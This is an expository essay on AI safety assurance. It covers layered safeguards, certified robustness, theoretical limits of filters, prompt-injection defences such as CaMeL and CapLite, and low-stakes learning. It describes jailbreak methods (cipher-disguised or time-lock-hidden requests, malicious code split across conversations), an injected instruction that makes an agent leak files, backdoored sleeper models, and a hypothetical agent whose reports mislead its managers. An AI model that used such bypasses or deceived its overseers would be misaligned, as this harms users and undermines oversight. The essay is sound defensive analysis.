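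The need for independent safety mechanisms became clear in January 1961, when a B-52 carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, one of the bombs had four of these mechanisms, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three. Only a low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. On other flights, short circuits or human error had left such switches in the armed position.

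Engineers at Sandia, the weapons laboratory where Weaver works, later concluded that they couldn't calculate the chance of a detonation from past accidents, because there had been too few and the next could be quite different. Instead, they tested components in fires and other extreme conditions, and found that circuit boards melted and made connections nobody had planned. They then based safety on a few simple parts whose behaviour they could predict. A barrier keeps electricity away from the parts that cause detonation. A switch in the barrier lets the arming signal through only after receiving a long, specific pattern, and locks permanently if it receives a wrong one. In a fire, a component essential to detonation fails before the barrier does.

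Weaver warns that engineers can multiply the failure rates of separate safety subsystems together only if the subsystems are independent, which is harder to achieve in more complex designs.

### A probability that holds against an attacker

The switch's pattern resembles a password. A crash is extremely unlikely to produce it, and someone who guesses wrong doesn't get another try. Cryptographers want the same protection without limiting the number of guesses. They assume an adaptive attacker, who knows everything about the system except a secret key and can choose the inputs.

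A standard test of encryption takes the form of a game. The attacker requests encrypted versions of as many messages as they like, then submits two messages of equal length. The defender flips a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and returns the result, and the attacker guesses which message it was. A blind guess is right half the time. The encryption is secure if, for every attacker with limited computing power,

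|P(correct guess) − 1/2| ≤ ε,

where ε is negligible. In theory, this means that as the key length *n* grows, ε eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant *c*. An attacker who makes n³ attempts, or n¹⁰, then still has a negligible chance.

Designers choose a key long enough to make guessing hopeless, since each extra bit doubles the attacker's work while adding very little to the defender's. A 128-bit key is one of 2¹²⁸ possibilities (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), so *q* different guesses find it with probability q/2¹²⁸. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second for ten years would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it. Unlike a bank card's PIN, such a key needs no limit on the number of guesses.

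A cipher's security depends mostly on the assumption that no attack is much faster than trying the keys one by one. Nobody has proved this for any cipher in common use. People trust these ciphers because experts have looked for shortcuts for decades and found none that makes a practical difference. Similar trust has been misplaced before. MD5, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file, was in wide use when Chinese researchers showed in 2004 how to make two files with the same fingerprint. By 2012, the makers of the Flame spyware had exploited the weakness to forge a Microsoft certificate.

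The key must also be random and secret. Between 2006 and 2008, a programming mistake in the Debian operating system left only about 32,768 possible keys of each type and length. Attackers could try them all, even though nothing was wrong with the encryption method.

An AI model that fails in 1% of tests has a failure rate far higher than cryptography's one in 2¹²⁸, and that rate also depends on the testers' choice of prompts, which an attacker can ignore. The cryptographic probability comes from the defender's random choice of key, so no input an attacker chooses improves the odds.

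Failed attempts also help an attacker break a model, as they did in Nasr and colleagues' tests. But with a sound cipher, a guess at the key that gets 127 of the 128 bits right looks as wrong as any other. Making the model's failures random wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, because an attacker would still need only about 100 attempts on average.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Cryptographers can state their assumptions in a short definition. Engineers of messier systems write a safety case, which divides the claim that the system is safe enough into smaller claims. An argument connects each claim to its evidence.

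Boeing's rating of MCAS could have been one branch of a safety case. The claim would be that a false activation is no worse than Major, and the argument would be that pilots will recognise and counter it within seconds. The evidence would have to show ordinary crews doing so, including when MCAS activates repeatedly. According to AirlineRatings, Boeing hadn't looked at repeated false activations. A reviewer who saw the argument written out this way would have had a good chance of noticing that this evidence was missing.

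Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people. Operators have to show that they have made risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under a 1949 British court decision, this means taking every precaution whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Suppose a £50,000 valve would lower the chance of an accident that kills ten people by one in 1,000 over the life of a plant. On average, it would save 0.01 lives, worth £20,000 if the regulator values a life at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the valve. Under ALARP, the operator might still have to install it, because a cost 2.5 times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate.

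ALARP is less helpful for an unrecoverable failure, because what counts as reasonable depends on the value someone puts on everything that would be lost. For nuclear weapons, the U.S. Department of Energy wants the likelihood of an unintended detonation to be "as low as reasonably practical", but it also requires at least two independent measures. Officials can waive the second measure only if they achieve adequate safety in another way and a senior official approves.

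Nancy Leveson, whose experiment with John Knight had shown that separately written programs fail together, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read doubtful evidence favourably. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe.

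A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the work largely as paperwork and failed to recognise the danger of having fuel so close to a very hot air duct.

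Defenders of safety cases reply that any form of approval can suffer from this bias. The 737 MAX went through detailed certification, and Boeing still relied on a convenient assumption about pilots. A written argument at least gives outsiders something specific to challenge. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but shorten them and rename them "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Some practitioners make authors record the strongest doubts about each claim and either answer them or admit that they remain.

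These remedies work only if someone has both a reason to find flaws and the authority to make people respond to them. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case on AI misuse, the red team has a reason because the company pays it for getting past the safeguards. But it tests only how long the safeguards hold, and nobody has a similar incentive to challenge the company's guess about how many people will attempt an attack.

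### Three layers that each miss 1%

Reviewers should be especially suspicious of claims that several layers of protection are independent. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, then adds one classifier that checks requests and another that checks answers. Each layer misses 1% of attacks. If the misses are independent, one attack in a million gets past all three layers. If all the misses have a single cause, any attack that gets past one layer also gets past the others, so 1% of attacks still get through.

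Most real systems are probably somewhere in between. Let *p* be each layer's miss rate, and suppose that a share β of the misses has a cause that defeats all three layers, while the rest are independent. The chance that all three miss is then

βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Chance that all three layers miss |
|---|---|
| **None** | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| **0.01%** | 1 in 500,000 |
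| **1%** | About 1 in 10,000 |
| **10%** | About 1 in 1,000 |
| **All** | 1 in 100 |

Even if one miss in 10,000 has a common cause, the risk doubles. If 10% of misses do, adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely reduce the risk, but halving that share would halve it.

An attacker can make a small overlap in what the layers miss matter much more. If none of the three layers can recognise a dangerous request written in some obscure code, an attacker who discovers this will write every request in that code.

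Attackers may not need a common cause of failure to get past every layer. If they can tell which layer stopped them, and can keep whatever got past the earlier layers while they work on the next one, they need about 100 tries for each layer, or 300 in total, instead of a million. A developer can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request.

### Do alignment methods fail together?

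Developers also hope to combine several alignment methods, which are ways of getting an AI system to behave as they intend. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines whether seven of these methods would fail under the same conditions.

Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies already train models. With human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. With AI feedback, another model rates the answers by following written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.

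In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and the developer uses the results to train a stronger one. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

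| Condition | Methods it could defeat |
|---|---|
| **Developers won't accept the cost of safety** | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| **AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps** | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| **Models learn early to fake good behaviour** | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering |
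| **AI systems collude** | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| **Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave widely** | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| **Judging work isn't much easier than doing it** | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| **Models generalise from training in dangerous ways** | All except Scientist AI |

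Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven weaknesses. A company that combines them may therefore get much less protection than the number of methods suggests. Debate and representation engineering share only one, the danger that a model generalises badly from its training. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining these two, although nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

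They also cite an experiment in which several methods failed together. Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a hidden backdoor that made them misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training against attacks did not remove it, even together.

The table records judgments rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Two methods can share a weakness without failing on the same occasion, and the analysis gives no probabilities for estimating β. Some entries are also debatable. For example, Dung and Mai write in their text that deception or collusion could undermine iterated amplification, but in their summary they list it as vulnerable to neither.

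The table lists few weaknesses for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, perhaps partly because researchers have little experience with them. Dung and Mai knew of no leading model trained by iterated amplification, and they expected Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Researchers have had far more opportunity to discover how human feedback fails.

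The analysis leaves out monitoring and other protections that work after training. Dung and Mai consider these promising additions because they differ so much from the seven methods. For example, a backup that an agent can't reach will restore a deleted database whether the agent was deceptive, badly trained or following a stranger's instructions.

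## What worst-case guarantees exist for AI systems, and what do they cost?

A backup that an agent can't reach is a safeguard outside the model. Researchers have also tried to prove things about models themselves, and have made the most progress with image-recognition models.

### Drowning out small changes

An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) gives an example in which a classifier labels a photo of a golden retriever "cabbage butterfly" after such a change. Most early defences failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

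Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that holds against every sufficiently small change. Their method makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise is larger than the attacker's change, so it drowns the change out. If the most common answer comes up with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change smaller than

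R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For 0.99 that position is 2.33, and for 0.01 it is −2.33. With σ at 0.5, the radius *R* is therefore 0.25 × 4.66, or about 1.16. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 levels.

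The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it holds however large or opaque the classifier is. But the owner has to estimate the two probabilities by sampling. Even if the classifier gives the same answer for every noisy copy, it takes 688 copies to be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99. Noise also makes pictures harder to recognise, as Cohen and colleagues found on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories.

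| Size of change covered | Correct when nobody attacks | Correct, and provably stays so |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 67% | 49% |
| **1.0** | 57% | 37% |
| **2.0** | 57% | 19% |
| **3.0** | 44% | 12% |

### Small changes to a text

This kind of guarantee works for pictures because a small change to the pixels leaves a dog looking like a dog. Text has no equally convenient way to measure how close two inputs are. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while translating it into French changes every word but preserves the meaning. Someone asking for help with a weapon can choose any wording, so a guarantee that covers only a few changed words misses most of what a real attacker would do.

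Guarantees of this limited kind now exist for language models. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that deletes random parts of a request instead of adding noise. In a simplified version, suppose a harmful request has 100 words, and the defence shows the model many random selections of ten words and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. If an attacker changes six words, 52% of the selections contain none of them. A model that refused 99% of the original selections will therefore still refuse at least 51% of the new ones, so the majority vote will still be to refuse. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker changes a seventh word.

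Cheng and colleagues train the model to cope with the gaps. Against attacks that use automated search to find effective strings of text, their defence cut the success rate on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. But that reduction was measured in tests, and the certificate still covers only a limited number of changes. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a related method that also works on models whose weights are secret. Neither certificate covers every rewording of a request.

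### Making bad behaviour rare isn't enough

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, training away a bad behaviour fails unless it removes the behaviour completely. The paper treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, where the ill-behaved part starts with a tiny weight α. When a prompt contains sentences that the ill-behaved part is more likely to write than the well-behaved part, the model's next words come increasingly from the ill-behaved part.

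Let β measure how strongly an average sentence of this kind favours the ill-behaved part. A prompt that brings the model's behaviour within ε of the ill-behaved part's, on a scale from −1 to 1, then needs no more than about

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. Suppose α is two in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, where α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. Five sentences are enough. Training that makes the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of α.

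A developer can put instructions for good behaviour at the start of every conversation, but an attacker can overcome them with a longer prompt, roughly in proportion to the length of the instructions. The developer can also generate *n* answers and pick the best, which adds only log(n)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs. In an experiment on Llama 2, the model began to behave badly after about as many sentences as the theory predicted. Wolf and colleagues could not extract a real ill-behaved part from the model, so they trained a second model to stand in for it.

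The theorem doesn't apply if α is zero, if the ill-behaved part isn't distinct enough, or if the model accepts only prompts too short to trigger the bad behavior. It also covers only the model, not any safeguards around it. The obvious response is to add a filter, since several sentences of openly vicious text are easy to spot.

### Getting past any filter

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) shows that a filter on a model's answers has to block everything or nothing if it must block every coded version of a forbidden text. This holds when a user can ask the model to answer in a secret code and the filter doesn't know which codes the user can read, because any harmless-looking poem could then be a coded version of forbidden instructions.

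This proof covers a harsher case than most real ones. A code that turns one particular poem into weapon instructions would have to contain much of the information in those instructions, so an attacker needs a general code, such as encryption, and a model that can apply it without mistakes. The proof also assumes that the filter sees only the answer, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not strictly apply to a filter that also reads the request.

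In their second attack, which doesn't need a code, a user asks for the parts of a malicious program in separate conversations, where each part is harmless, and puts them together afterwards. No filter that checks one conversation at a time can prevent this, but the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a model allowed to give only two answers could still reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time. A text of 1,000 characters would take about 8,000 questions, enough that a company could notice.

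*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that reads the request but is much faster than the model it protects. The paper's proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The solver has to square a number repeatedly, perhaps billions of times, and can't speed this up with more computers. The maker can take a shortcut because they know two secret prime numbers.

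The attacker locks a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle. The puzzle looks like random digits, and the attacker uses those digits to make the random choices when writing an ordinary-looking prompt. A model with enough time can recover the digits from the prompt, solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A much faster filter can't tell the prompt from an innocent one if time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe.

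Quanta Magazine's headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is too strong. Ball and colleagues proved that no fast outside filter can protect certain models, which they built to look for hidden puzzles. They did not prove that any model now on sale looks for such puzzles. Their result also does not rule out protection by filters that are as powerful as the model or that can see inside it.

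A second theorem covers filters on a model's answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. It applies only where judging the harm is so hard that no one can do it quickly, as with a business plan whose bad effects appear years later.

A simpler version of the attack works on real filters. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. It let through 34% of them, and 88% after the researchers disguised them with a simple cipher. The protected model still has to decode the prompt and agree to answer it, so these aren't rates of successful jailbreaks.

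### How defenders reply

Defenders can respond by removing the assumptions. Higham recommends reading impossibility results in general as a guide to which assumption a better design should break. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that reads each answer together with the request, which gives it a better chance of recognising a code. The classifier is combined with a probe that reads the model's internal activations, which an outside filter has no access to. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations.

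After more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester had found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. On a test of difficult science questions, an older Claude model's score fell from 74% to 49% with one kind of disguise and to 32% with another, so someone who gets past the filter may receive bad instructions. These results show good statistical mitigation, but Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust.

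Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, worked out when a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. For a model that could produce any text of any length, such a filter exists if and only if an algorithm can always decide whether a text is forbidden. A ban on listed phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a file does not, because a theorem from 1953 shows that no algorithm can work out the behaviour of every possible program from its text.

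A filter can still block every forbidden output if it also blocks some permitted ones, and the simplest such filter blocks everything. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum average error rate, so a filter for an undecidable rule might be wrong only once in a million ordinary uses. For outputs up to a fixed length, an exact filter always exists in principle, although nobody may know how to build it.

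Amer and colleagues also prove that software can exactly enforce a ban on specified agent actions if it sees each action just before it happens and can stop it. Nobody can always tell from a program's text whether it will delete a file, but an operating system can refuse the deletion when the program attempts it. This works only if someone can list the harmful actions and no action can bypass the check.

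### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If an agent can read a company's files and send email, hidden instructions in a web page it reads can cause it to email the files to a stranger.

Removing any one of the three prevents this theft. Without private data, there is nothing to steal; without untrusted content, the attacker has no way to give the agent instructions; and without an outgoing channel, the agent can't send the files out even if it follows the attacker's instructions. This protection doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack, which is why Willison considers it the only reliable defence against such theft.

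An inbox contains both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can send an email. The outgoing channel is therefore the only part that the owner of an email assistant can remove, and Willison thinks it is generally the easiest. Removing it completely means stopping the assistant from opening web addresses and loading pictures as well as sending emails, because all three can carry data out. The assistant can still summarise messages and draft replies, but its owner has to press "send".

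Removing the outgoing channel protects the data only from theft. An injected instruction could still make the agent delete the files or tell its owner that a fake invoice is genuine.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Many useful tasks need all three ingredients. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design that keeps all three but controls how they combine. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a team's message channel and send him the sales figures.

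1. A privileged model, which sees the user's request but not the channel, writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the figures there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
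5. Before the interpreter sends anything, a policy written in advance checks the labels and allows or refuses the step.

If a message in the channel contains the instruction "also forward the password file", nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. The message could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. In that case, the labels show that the address came from an untrusted message, and a suitable policy blocks the program from sending the figures there.

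CaMeL therefore rules out any step that isn't in the program and any data transfer that the policy forbids. It doesn't ensure that permitted values are true. An attacker could change the meeting time that the quarantined model extracts, or put a false statement into a summary. If the program chooses between two steps based on a message, whoever wrote the message can influence the choice. CaMeL also doesn't correct mistakes in the program or the policy.

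### What CaMeL costs

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL in AgentDojo on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. With no attack and no defence, the agents completed 59.4% of tasks on average. With CaMeL, they completed 24.9% and used more than three times as many tokens. CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 2,322 to 20 out of 13,935.

Whether CaMeL is worth adopting depends on the harm it prevents. Suppose each completed task is worth £1 and one task in 1,000 contains an attack. For every 1,000 tasks, a company that adopts CaMeL loses £345 of work and prevents about 0.165 successful attacks. It comes out ahead if a successful attack costs more than about £2,100. The theft of a customer database would cost far more than that, but a misdirected meeting invitation would cost much less.

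These figures are probably too pessimistic for the best models. Much of the loss came from small models failing to write a working program, with one failing in 68% of attempts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at writing code. But some of the loss comes from the policies themselves. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of banking tasks it completes.

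Simplified versions of CaMeL may not keep its guarantee. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a "CaMeL-style" gate that checked commands against a policy but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model. The gate did not measurably reduce successful attacks.

### Later designs

Xu and colleagues also tested three defences in which the agent's own model writes the rules that software then enforces. Attacks succeeded against one defence on 14 of the 15 models, against another on 13, and against the third on 11. The software enforced the rules correctly, but the models had written rules that let the attacks through.

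In the CapLite design, fixed software derives the rules from the tool descriptions. A model that has seen only the user's request commits to a list of changes, such as sending a message or making a payment, before the agent reads anything else. The software then allows a change only if the user stated the recipient, amount or object in the request, or confirmed it afterwards. If the user asks the agent to pay "the amount on the invoice", the agent has to ask the user to confirm the amount.

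None of 13,935 attempted attacks on CapLite succeeded, as its construction implies. When not under attack, it completed 28.1% of tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, and used less than a fifth as many tokens. It can't handle tasks that need a plan with loops or choices.

CapLite guarantees that injected text can't add a change or redirect one to a target the user didn't state. It doesn't control what the agent writes in a message. Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to a supplier at a stated address, and the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to include last month's bank statement. The user chose the recipient, so CapLite would allow the reply.

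Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks CaMeL's program before any of it runs. It converts the program into a map of every possible execution path and searches for one that breaks a rule such as "never cut off a computer without approval". If it finds one, it sends the path back to the model, which rewrites the program. This helps when an irreversible step comes late in a plan, because the agent doesn't have to stop partway and undo its earlier steps. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT will sometimes reject a safe plan.

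Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's labelling. First, CaMeL labels a value as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it, but not when such a step could have changed it and didn't. A program can therefore reveal whether a bank balance is above some threshold by leaving a value unchanged. Second, CaMeL retries a program after a policy refusal, and whether a refusal occurred can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question about a secret. Twenty such answers are enough to identify one balance among a million. An attacker who controls only the data would still need a program with the right structure to exploit these gaps.

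They then built a system without these gaps and gave a computer-checked proof that secret data can influence what an outsider sees only through explicit exceptions or through whether the program finishes. An agent running on it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does with its policies switched off. Attacks still succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, so the theorem evidently doesn't cover everything the test counts as an attack.

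### Isolation and limits on the network

Companies can also run an agent in a sandbox, where it can access only chosen files and programs, or in a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer. Both protections are much older than language models. They prevent the agent from reading or deleting anything outside, unless the isolation software has a flaw or someone has configured it badly. The agent can still destroy anything inside. It can also use any password it finds there, so isolation would have saved PocketOS's database only if the agent couldn't have reached the access token.

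*The Framing Gap* (2026) tested ways of stopping an agent from leaking a secret. A model specially trained to resist prompt injection still leaked it in 32.5% of attacks. An allow-list, which restricts the network addresses the agent can contact, stopped the leaks without examining the text, but it also blocked legitimate traffic to addresses not on the list. CaMeL's separation stopped the leaks too, because the model that read the hostile page never had the secret.

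An allow-list can't stop leaks through the addresses it permits. If the agent may post to a public code-sharing site, an attacker can read the stolen data there. The boundary also has to include other agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a case in which one agent reads an instruction hidden in a database and passes it to a second agent, which handles email and treats the message as a trusted request.

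| Protection | What it rules out, if correctly built | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing one part of the trifecta** | Theft of private data by prompt injection | Deleted files, false answers |
| **CaMeL** | Steps outside the program, transfers the policy forbids | False values and summaries, errors in the program or policy, leaks through gaps in the labels |
| **CapLite** | Changes the user didn't request, targets the user didn't state or confirm | Misleading or indiscreet messages, false answers |
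| **Sandbox or virtual machine** | Direct access to files and programs outside it | Damage inside it, misuse of passwords and network access |
| **Network allow-list** | Connections to unlisted addresses | Leaks through listed addresses, damage to local files |

None of these helps if the user is the attacker. Someone who asks a model for weapon instructions doesn't need it to send an email or run a program, because the answer itself is harmful.

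### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending such guarantees to what an AI system does in the physical world. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of failure is below some limit.

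For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how meals and insulin change blood sugar, including their uncertainties. The specification might be that blood sugar never falls below a dangerous level. The verifier would have to show that this holds for every meal and every starting condition that the equations allow. Nobody has to understand the AI system's reasoning. If the system proposes a dose without a valid proof, the pump can fall back on a simple, cautious rule.

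The main objection is that nobody can describe the real world well enough. If the equations leave out exercise, a patient who goes for a run may collapse even if the proof is correct. Engineers can add exercise, illness and a blocked tube, but they cannot prove that the list is complete. Littlewood and Strigini had the same worry about proofs of ordinary software.

The problem is much worse for a general-purpose assistant. Guaranteeing that it never helps anyone cause a mass-casualty attack would require a model of what millions of people know, want and might do with its answers. Ball and colleagues argue that in some cases the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out. Amer and colleagues add that a perfectly enforced rule can still be the wrong rule, and that blocking too much can also do harm, for instance by withholding a warning.

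Supporters can reply that the world model doesn't have to include everything. It can allow for more outcomes than could really occur, and a system with a narrow job needs only a narrow model. Engineers already rely on such models for bridges and aircraft. This reply seems right for the insulin pump, and perhaps for a power grid, but it is much less convincing where the danger comes from people looking for something the model left out.

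### When AI writes the proofs

Another old objection was that formal proofs take too much work. Proving even a small operating system correct took experts years. This objection is far weaker in 2026 because AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer checks line by line. The checker rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

Making proofs easier to produce should help most with the ordinary software around a model. The interpreter in a CaMeL-like system, the sandbox, and the program that enforces a payment limit are all small enough to specify exactly, and errors in them can defeat the whole protection. Garby and colleagues' system is an early example of this work, which AI could make routine.

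But a proof establishes only the statement that someone chose to prove. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of patients by urgency, and specifies only that the output must be in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does in seconds. Someone has to notice that the specification should also have required every patient to appear. If an AI writes the specification too, a person still has to read it and decide whether it matches what the company wants.

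This difficulty is smaller in mathematics, because the statement of a theorem contains everything that matters to its truth. A faster theorem prover doesn't supply the missing facts about a patient's body or an attacker's plans, and it doesn't help prove that a language model is harmless until someone can define "harmless" for every possible conversation. But a company can already specify that an agent may not pay anyone more than £500 a day, and could now have the program that enforces this limit proved correct at a reasonable cost.

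## When can an AI's mistakes be corrected, and when is there only one try?

If software guarantees that an agent can't pay out more than £500 a day, its owner can let it make mistakes and learn from them. In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called situations like this low-stakes, meaning that no small number of decisions matters much and only the average quality of many decisions counts. Developers can then let an AI system act, see what goes wrong and retrain it on the results. They don't have to foresee every difficult situation, because the system can do only limited harm in a new kind of situation before it learns to handle it.

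Low stakes also require that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control of important resources. These conditions depend more on a system's surroundings than on the system itself, so a company can partly create them, for example with payment limits, delays and backups.

### How retraining limits the loss

Christiano stated the goal with three quantities. The first, ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the most that a single decision can cost. The second, *k*, is how far training lags behind: developers can train the system on the result of one decision before it makes the decision *k* places later. The third, *T*, is the total number of decisions. Developers compare the system with an ideal one that always acts as they intend. Learning theorists call the difference between the two regret, and in the low-stakes setting the total regret should stay within

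O(ρk√T).

The O notation omits a constant factor. The loss over *T* decisions can be at most ρT, so as a share of that maximum it is about k/√T. Suppose an agent decides on refunds of up to £50, training lags by ten decisions, and the constant factor is 1.

| Number of decisions | Limit on the loss (ρk√T) | Most that could be lost (ρT) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | £50,000 | £500,000 | 10% |
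| **1,000,000** | £500,000 | £50 million | 1% |

The agent keeps learning, so the loss grows only tenfold when it makes 100 times as many decisions. If training lagged by 1,000 decisions instead of ten, the relative loss would fall much more slowly, and the company would need 100 million decisions to bring it down to 10%.

The formula comes from replacing the ideal system's decisions with the real ones, one at a time. Each replacement loses at most ρ, and the total regret is the sum of these losses. Training on the results makes later losses smaller. Mathematicians have proved that the sum grows only with √T for a class of simple learning problems. Neural networks fall outside this class, but Christiano expected them to behave similarly in practice.

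Retraining corrects only behaviour that scores badly on the training objective. If the company trains its refund agent to maximise customer ratings, the agent will learn to pay everyone who complains, and more retraining will make it better at this. The formula assumes an objective that measures the true value of each decision, including its later effects, which nobody can calculate exactly because some effects take years to appear. Christiano proposed the low-stakes setting partly so that researchers could work on finding a good objective without also having to prevent sudden disasters.

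He also warned that people can lose control even when every decision is small. Suppose a company lets its agent choose suppliers, then negotiate the contracts, and later write the reports that managers use to judge the agent's work. Each change is minor and reversible. After five years, the managers may no longer understand the business well enough to notice that the reports are misleading. Retraining the agent doesn't help at that point, because the results they would train it on come from the same reports.

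### When one mistake is enough

The formula is useless if a single decision can destroy everything. Suppose one mistake by the refund agent could also bankrupt the company, which is worth £50 million. Then ρ is £50 million, and after a million decisions the formula's upper limit on the loss is £500 billion, or 10,000 times the company's value.

An irreparable mistake also prevents the agent from learning by trial and error. An agent that pays a false refund can learn not to pay the next one, but if it bankrupts the company, it has no later decisions to improve.

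Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no mistake is catastrophic. Most algorithms with proven limits on regret essentially try every kind of behaviour and keep what works. That is acceptable for choosing which advertisement to show, but not for a surgical robot.

### An agent that can ask a mentor

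Plaut and his co-authors study an agent that, at each step, sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. For example, a hospital's AI system might choose between a full and a reduced dose of a drug, with a doctor as its mentor. Each action has some chance, μ, of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes μ, just as a doctor who gives a risky dose that does no harm doesn't learn how close the patient came to dying.

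The chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product of the chances at each step. The agent's regret is therefore

(μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T for the mentor) − (μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T for the agent).

In ordinary learning theory, it is enough for the average regret per step to approach zero. When mistakes can't be corrected, the total regret has to approach zero, because small risks add up over many steps.

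The agent also needs a way to apply what it has learned from the mentor to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if an action was right in one situation, taking it in a similar one adds little risk, at most in proportion to how much the two situations differ.

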